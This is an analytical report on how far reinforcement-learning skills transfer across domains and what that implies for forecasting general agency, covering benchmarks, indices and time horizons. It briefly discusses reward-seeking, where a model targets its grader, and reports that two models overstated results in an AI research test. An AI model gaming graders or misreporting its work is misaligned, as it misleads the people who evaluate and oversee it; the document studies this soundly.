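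An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests why variety matters. A trick that works in one environment gets practice only there, while a general habit also benefits from practice elsewhere. Take a fixed budget of 10,000 units of practice, and suppose that a trick improves three times as fast as a general habit per unit, but that 10% of the habit's practice in each environment carries over to every other:

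| Environments | Practice in each | Progress of a local trick | Progress of the general habit in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,090 |

The trick wins with one environment or ten, and the general habit wins beyond 21, although the total amount of training is the same. If only 1% carried over, the habit would reach 199 with 100 environments and would still lose. In *Physics of RL*, the amount of transfer depends on how similar the environments are, so variety helps only if they have enough in common. *Physics of RL* describes some of its model's assumptions as unrealistic, including that transfer from each environment simply adds up.

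This could explain why the small-model experiments and the recent commercial models had different results. Training on 3,000 maths problems does little to make a model learn anything that works beyond maths. A company that trains on thousands of different tasks may teach habits such as keeping a record or testing a guess, which would help at Earthborne Rangers even if no card game were among the tasks. In the closest published test, Tong and colleagues found that training on questions from 20 games helped more than training on questions from 4. But variety can also leave a model with too few successes to learn from, as in the code-interpreter experiments, where the model almost never solved many of the 107 tasks.

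The habit that spreads need not be useful. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that. Since nearly every benchmark has a grader, a reward-seeking model could improve on many benchmarks at once and look as if it had transferred a skill, without becoming more useful where nobody is grading. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so general habits and reward-seeking aren't the same thing. The evidence on how often reward-seeking emerges is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it grew during the training of o3, but when vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on the open model Olmo 3, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect didn't appear.

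### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effect of training text from that of practice by using an invented game, which nobody has written about. They could give one copy of an open model a textbook of annotated games, a second copy reinforcement learning with a checker, a third copy both, and a fourth neither. If text matters most, the first copy should do nearly as well as the third. The chess results of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggest instead that the third copy would gain more than the first two combined, because the text makes the practice more effective.

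To test the effect of checkers, researchers need to control how often a model succeeds. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* proposes filtering the problems so that both groups in a comparison get the same number of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Doing this for maths, planning and chess would show whether maths improves faster only because models start with more successes there. If chess still improved more slowly, researchers could reward each move instead of the whole line and see whether the remaining gap closed.

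Giving a model two kinds of help on the same puzzles can show whether it has trouble with search or with state tracking. In one condition, software would show the model the correct position after every move it considers, while the model still chose which lines to explore. In the other, the software would also do the exploring. A model that recovers with the first kind of help had trouble tracking the position, and one that recovers only with the second had trouble searching. The puzzles should come in pairs with solutions of equal length, one with dead ends and one without, so that difficulty caused by length isn't mistaken for difficulty caused by search.

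To test the interface explanation, every model should play in the same few harnesses before and after training, and developers should design those harnesses using games that are not in the test. ARC Prize already publishes both a plain score and one with preserved reasoning, but only for finished commercial models. Companies could run the same comparison on their own models before and after each stage of training.

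To test the prediction about variety, researchers should train models on the same number of problems, for example 10,000, drawn from 1, 10 or 100 domains, then test them on domains that resemble the training domains to different degrees. Some test tasks should give the model no sign that its answer will be scored. If the gains from variety disappear on those tasks, the model has learned to rely on signs of grading.

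## What uneven transfer means for forecasting general agency

General agency is the ability to pursue goals over many steps in settings that a system's developers did not train it for. If skill in maths and code transferred freely, a forecaster could judge progress towards general agency from a few benchmarks, whereas with no transfer every new setting would need its own training. Experiments on long tasks suggest that transfer is real but modest. The large gaps that closed in 2026 were all in domains where a program can score the results.

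### From office work to software

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, ran the most direct test of transfer between long tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks that imitate office work, such as combining spreadsheets, searching files and arranging calendars. None involves software engineering. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 steps, and a checker counts how many criteria the finished files meet.

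The base model rarely finished a task, so the researchers first had it imitate 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They then applied reinforcement learning, going through the 363 tasks once. These are the scores with one attempt per problem:

| Test | What it covers | Before | After | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | The same kind of work as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
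| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing real software | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling other software correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The gain in software repair was a third of the gain on new office tasks. The researchers trained the model only once and give no confidence intervals. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 problems, so the model solved about 42 more than before. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 10 points for the gain. That interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of problems, and a second training run could have ended a few points higher or lower. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to two or three problems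 and could easily be due to chance.

The model's working habits also changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. The base model had made some similar mistakes in both domains. Asked to schedule only courses of a certain level, it noted the rule, broke it while fixing a different problem and then marked the schedule as correct. In a software task, it ran into an outdated test and restored the behaviour it was supposed to change. A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), attributes the transfer to better "goal-directed execution", which means choosing the right sub-goals, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, keeping the larger requirement in mind and checking the result. It presents the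 link between long tasks and these habits as a hypothesis.

Other explanations are possible. An attempt that met none of the criteria could still earn a reward of up to 0.40 if the model made at least six tool calls, used more than three different tools and ended normally. A model that had only learned to keep trying and finish would do better on almost any test, and the researchers did not train a version without this bonus. Kimi K2.6 may also have passed on habits from its own training in software, and the experiment can't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. Toolathlon is a weaker test of transfer than the software benchmarks because the training tasks reused some of its tools. All the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit if such data improved models broadly.

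A second and third pass through the same 363 tasks did not improve the model and eventually made it worse. Mehta and colleagues suspect that more varied tasks would help more than repetition.

In October, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) followed this up in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks using only reinforcement learning. The reward was the share of requested checks that the model's code passed, or zero if the code broke anything that had worked before.

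| Test | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing software) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (building complete systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The statistical evidence is stronger here, since chance would produce so large a difference across the five independent sets of problems less than once in a thousand times. But the researchers again trained only once. The training and the tests were all coding, so the results show transfer to harder and longer coding work rather than to a new domain. SWE-Marathon is the most interesting case because experts estimate that some of its projects would take a person up to 400 hours, and nothing in the training came close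 to that length. The model solved five projects, up from one, which is too few to establish how large the effect is.

Before training, Kimi's failed attempts on DeepSWE passed a median of 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The model could already do most of the work, and training mainly taught it to finish. As with the long puzzles, a big gain on such a benchmark doesn't require much new skill.

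### How forecasters draw a single trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and looks for the values that best fit the published scores. In simplified form:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

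σ again turns any number into a probability, and the slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a slope of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model 14 points higher scores 80%. The benchmarks don't all need to have tested the same set of models, as long as enough models were tested on more than one benchmark to link them.

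Epoch AI's capability index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In data from 1 September 2026, the best reasoning-trained models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. If the trend continues, the best model in January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. Epoch AI had earlier found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. The three were its own index, METR's time horizon for software tasks and an index of maths benchmarks. Checkable rewards work best in maths and software, so the acceleration of these measures doesn't show that progress accelerated equally elsewhere.

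An index can rise steadily while a particular skill goes up and down. OpenAI's models show this for chess:

| Model | Released | Epoch Capabilities Index | Chess rating (Lichess scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 1,430 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 1,072 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 1,148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 1,587 |

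From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the index score rose by 9 points and the chess rating fell by more than 900. Models with similar index scores can also differ greatly on a single test. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7 and GPT-4.1 scores 137.5, but DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly eight times as many of the competition planning problems. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are half a point apart on the index, yet in July Opus 5 scored about four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

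The size of a point is also partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. So a straight line at 14 points a year shows that models keep overtaking harder benchmarks at a regular pace, but it doesn't show that some underlying quantity grows at a constant rate.

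METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures progress by how long tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. For example, if a model has a four-hour horizon and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. In METR's first data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold a year.

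The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

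Equal proportional increases in human task time are not equally hard for models, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits one line through both ranges treats the two increases as equally hard.

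Outside software, the time a task takes people also relates differently to how hard it is for models. People needed only a few minutes for each of Epoch AI's chess puzzles, but GPT-5.6 Sol got more than a third of them wrong. We can't infer from a model's time horizon on software tasks how long a chess, timetabling or board-game problem it can handle.

METR has begun to add other kinds of work. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon on tasks with automatic checks kept growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the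 designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they are close to what a researcher does and no program can grade them.

### Whether the scores share one ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how few hidden abilities could explain this pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance.

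*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined the question more closely, using twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step tasks. Among the 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the sample is small enough that the true drop could be zero. The two studies took their scores from the same website, Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

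Zhu also tried to predict each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven. A single average score explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three-factor advantage disappeared, and even reversed, when Zhu used a different family of statistical models. The average score therefore predicts most of the difference between current models on these tests.

None of this establishes that skills transfer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all. The link to release date that Zhu found fits either world.

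Epoch AI takes the second-strongest component, after the general one, as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models scored high on it if they did well on computer-use tasks relative to vision and advanced maths. The highest scorers were all versions of Claude, which matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Balrog, a collection of video games, is evidence on the other side. It contributed about as much to the general component as LiveBench, a broad set of questions, and models that were better at everything else were also better at these games.

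Such studies mostly use benchmarks that AI companies watch. These benchmarks rarely cover chess, timetables or obscure board games, where the scores of strong models have diverged. A general factor estimated from popular tests therefore probably overstates how well the same models would do on an unpopular one.

### What forecasters conclude

If transfer is weak, developers have to train each skill separately and general agency arrives slowly. The small-model experiments support this view, since maths training barely improved logic scores. Uneven skills also reduce success on long tasks more than they reduce an average score. Suppose a job needs five abilities, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and 20% of the time at the fifth. Its average is 76%, but its chance of completing the job is 13%. This is a worst case, because an agent can sometimes work around a weakness, as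 models do when they use a solver for scheduling. The calculation still shows how an index can climb for years before a system can do a whole job unaided.

The office experiment and the gains from practice at Earthborne Rangers count against the strict version of this view, because in both cases models improved at something their known training did not include. But transfer of a few points per experiment is too little to make separate training unnecessary.

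A forecaster can accept weak transfer and still expect rapid progress if developers can train models on nearly everything. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach and expects broad gains to continue as long as growth and investment pay for them. Automating the writing of tasks would lower the cost. Surge AI's researchers needed people to write their office tasks, whereas Code2Logic generated its game questions automatically. But when a language model writes the program that checks answers, it can misread the task. Training also can't cover settings that didn't exist when it ended, so an agent that works in new settings would still need to learn on the job.

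The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has to match the best humans at only one skill, AI research. At the start of 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel saw AI advance in domains with checkable answers and concluded that AI research would follow. The essay also relies on METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress. On this view, gaps in chess or scheduling don't matter much, because automated researchers would close them.

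The argument depends on AI research being similar enough to maths and code. Parts of it are similar, since a new training method either raises a score or doesn't. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested this part by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it. The first two results cover one problem and models from the summer, so they measure research ability at that time rather than forecast it. They do show that a measurable goal was not enough. An experiment that takes hours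 to run and thousands of dollars to repeat gives a model far fewer attempts than a maths problem.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel agreed with critics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. Patel had argued the same for a year and a half, so Patel's forecast doesn't assume that current models can already replace office workers. That limit may matter less if the first reliable gains from practice at a board game carry over to real jobs.

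Others expect the gaps to close as larger models and longer training bring general improvements, even in neglected domains. The rise in scores on the planning competition problems with newer models supports this view. OpenAI's chess ratings are hard to reconcile with it, and models are still weak at recognising impossible planning problems after two years of growth. The effect of scale is hard for outsiders to isolate because companies enlarge their models and add new training tasks at the same time.

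The debate that Patel hosted between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil shows how far people can agree about the near future and still differ on dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, summarises their forecasts:

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intelligence explosion that gives AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% | About 20% |
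| Expectation for 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed |
| Full automation | – | Median of 2040 |

Steam is the largest shop for computer games, so if Erdil's forecast for 2027 is right, most gaps of the kind that language models have shown in games would close. But Erdil expects full automation 13 years later. A forecaster can therefore expect nearly all gaps in structured domains to close soon without expecting general agency to follow at once. Much of the remaining disagreement is about work that no program can score, where results such as METR's two judgement tasks matter more than another solved game.

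These views lead to different predictions about domains that have exact rules but no commercial interest for companies. If skills need separate training, models should stay weak there for years. If scale is enough, the weakness should fade as models improve in general, at about the pace of the index. If developers train on everything they can generate, progress should come in sudden jumps, as it did in chess, and at different times for different companies.

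### How to read a weak score

A forecaster can compare earlier weak results with what happened next:

| Weak result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from practice at Earthborne Rangers (July 2026) | Three models improved substantially | Less than 5 months |
| GPT-5.5 rated about 500 at chess (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra rated 1,996 | 5 months |
| 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 62.7% with the standard harness | 6 months |
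| o1-preview solved 37% of small planning problems written in random strings (September 2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of much larger ones | 17 months |
| o1-preview recognised 27% of impossible planning problems (September 2024) | Agents recognised under 10% in a different test in 2026 | Not closed |

Where gaps closed, a program could score every attempt, and the models had often failed through carelessness, poor memory or an awkward harness rather than because the task was beyond them. Where the gap stayed open, checking an answer requires information that the problem doesn't contain. For similar reasons, it is hard to check whether a schedule meets unstated preferences or whether an experiment is useful, so failures at those tasks are better predictors of later failure. Five cases are too few for a reliable base rate, and they are not a random sample. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks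 attract attention when the best models do badly on them, and this attention may lead companies to train for them. A low score on a little-known test is therefore more likely to last than an equally low score on a famous one.

Forecasters should date a score by when the model was released, not when the paper was published. *The Illusion of Thinking* drew much of its evidence from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has an index score of 141.8. Claude Fable 5 scores almost 21 points higher, equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Papers on planning and scheduling published in 2026 often tested models from 2025, so a reader who treats their results as current will start with too pessimistic a view of what models can do.

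When several models have taken a test, the index can be used to estimate roughly how another model would score. GPT-5, with an index score of 150, solved 57% of the competition planning problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 154.6, solved 68%. In the formula above, that is a slope of 0.10 per index point. The slope from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 is 0.05. Extending from Gemini 3.1 Pro at these two slopes predicts that a model with Claude Fable 5's index score of 162.5 would solve between 76% and 83%. The same method would have failed badly for chess, where the ratings of OpenAI's models fell as the index rose, so it is only worth using on tests where scores have so far risen with the index.

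The harness, meaning the software and rules used to run a test, can also lower a model's score. If it discards the model's reasoning, forbids code or cuts answers short, forecasters should treat a weak score as a lower limit on ability. They should make a large allowance for this on long interactive tasks such as ARC-AGI-3, and a small one on one-shot questions with generous limits. The allowance should be close to zero when several harnesses produce the same poor result, as with the models that played Earthborne Rangers in July with and without programming tools.

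A sudden success deserves the same scepticism, because the company may have trained the model on similar tasks. First results on a new, unpublished test are better evidence of general agency, especially when the test can be repeated and shows whether the model improves with experience. The three unpublished planning domains that GPT-5.6 Sol handled through code were a test of this kind. So was SWE-Marathon, which appeared after Surge AI had collected its training tasks. Such tests stop being new once developers start to train for them.
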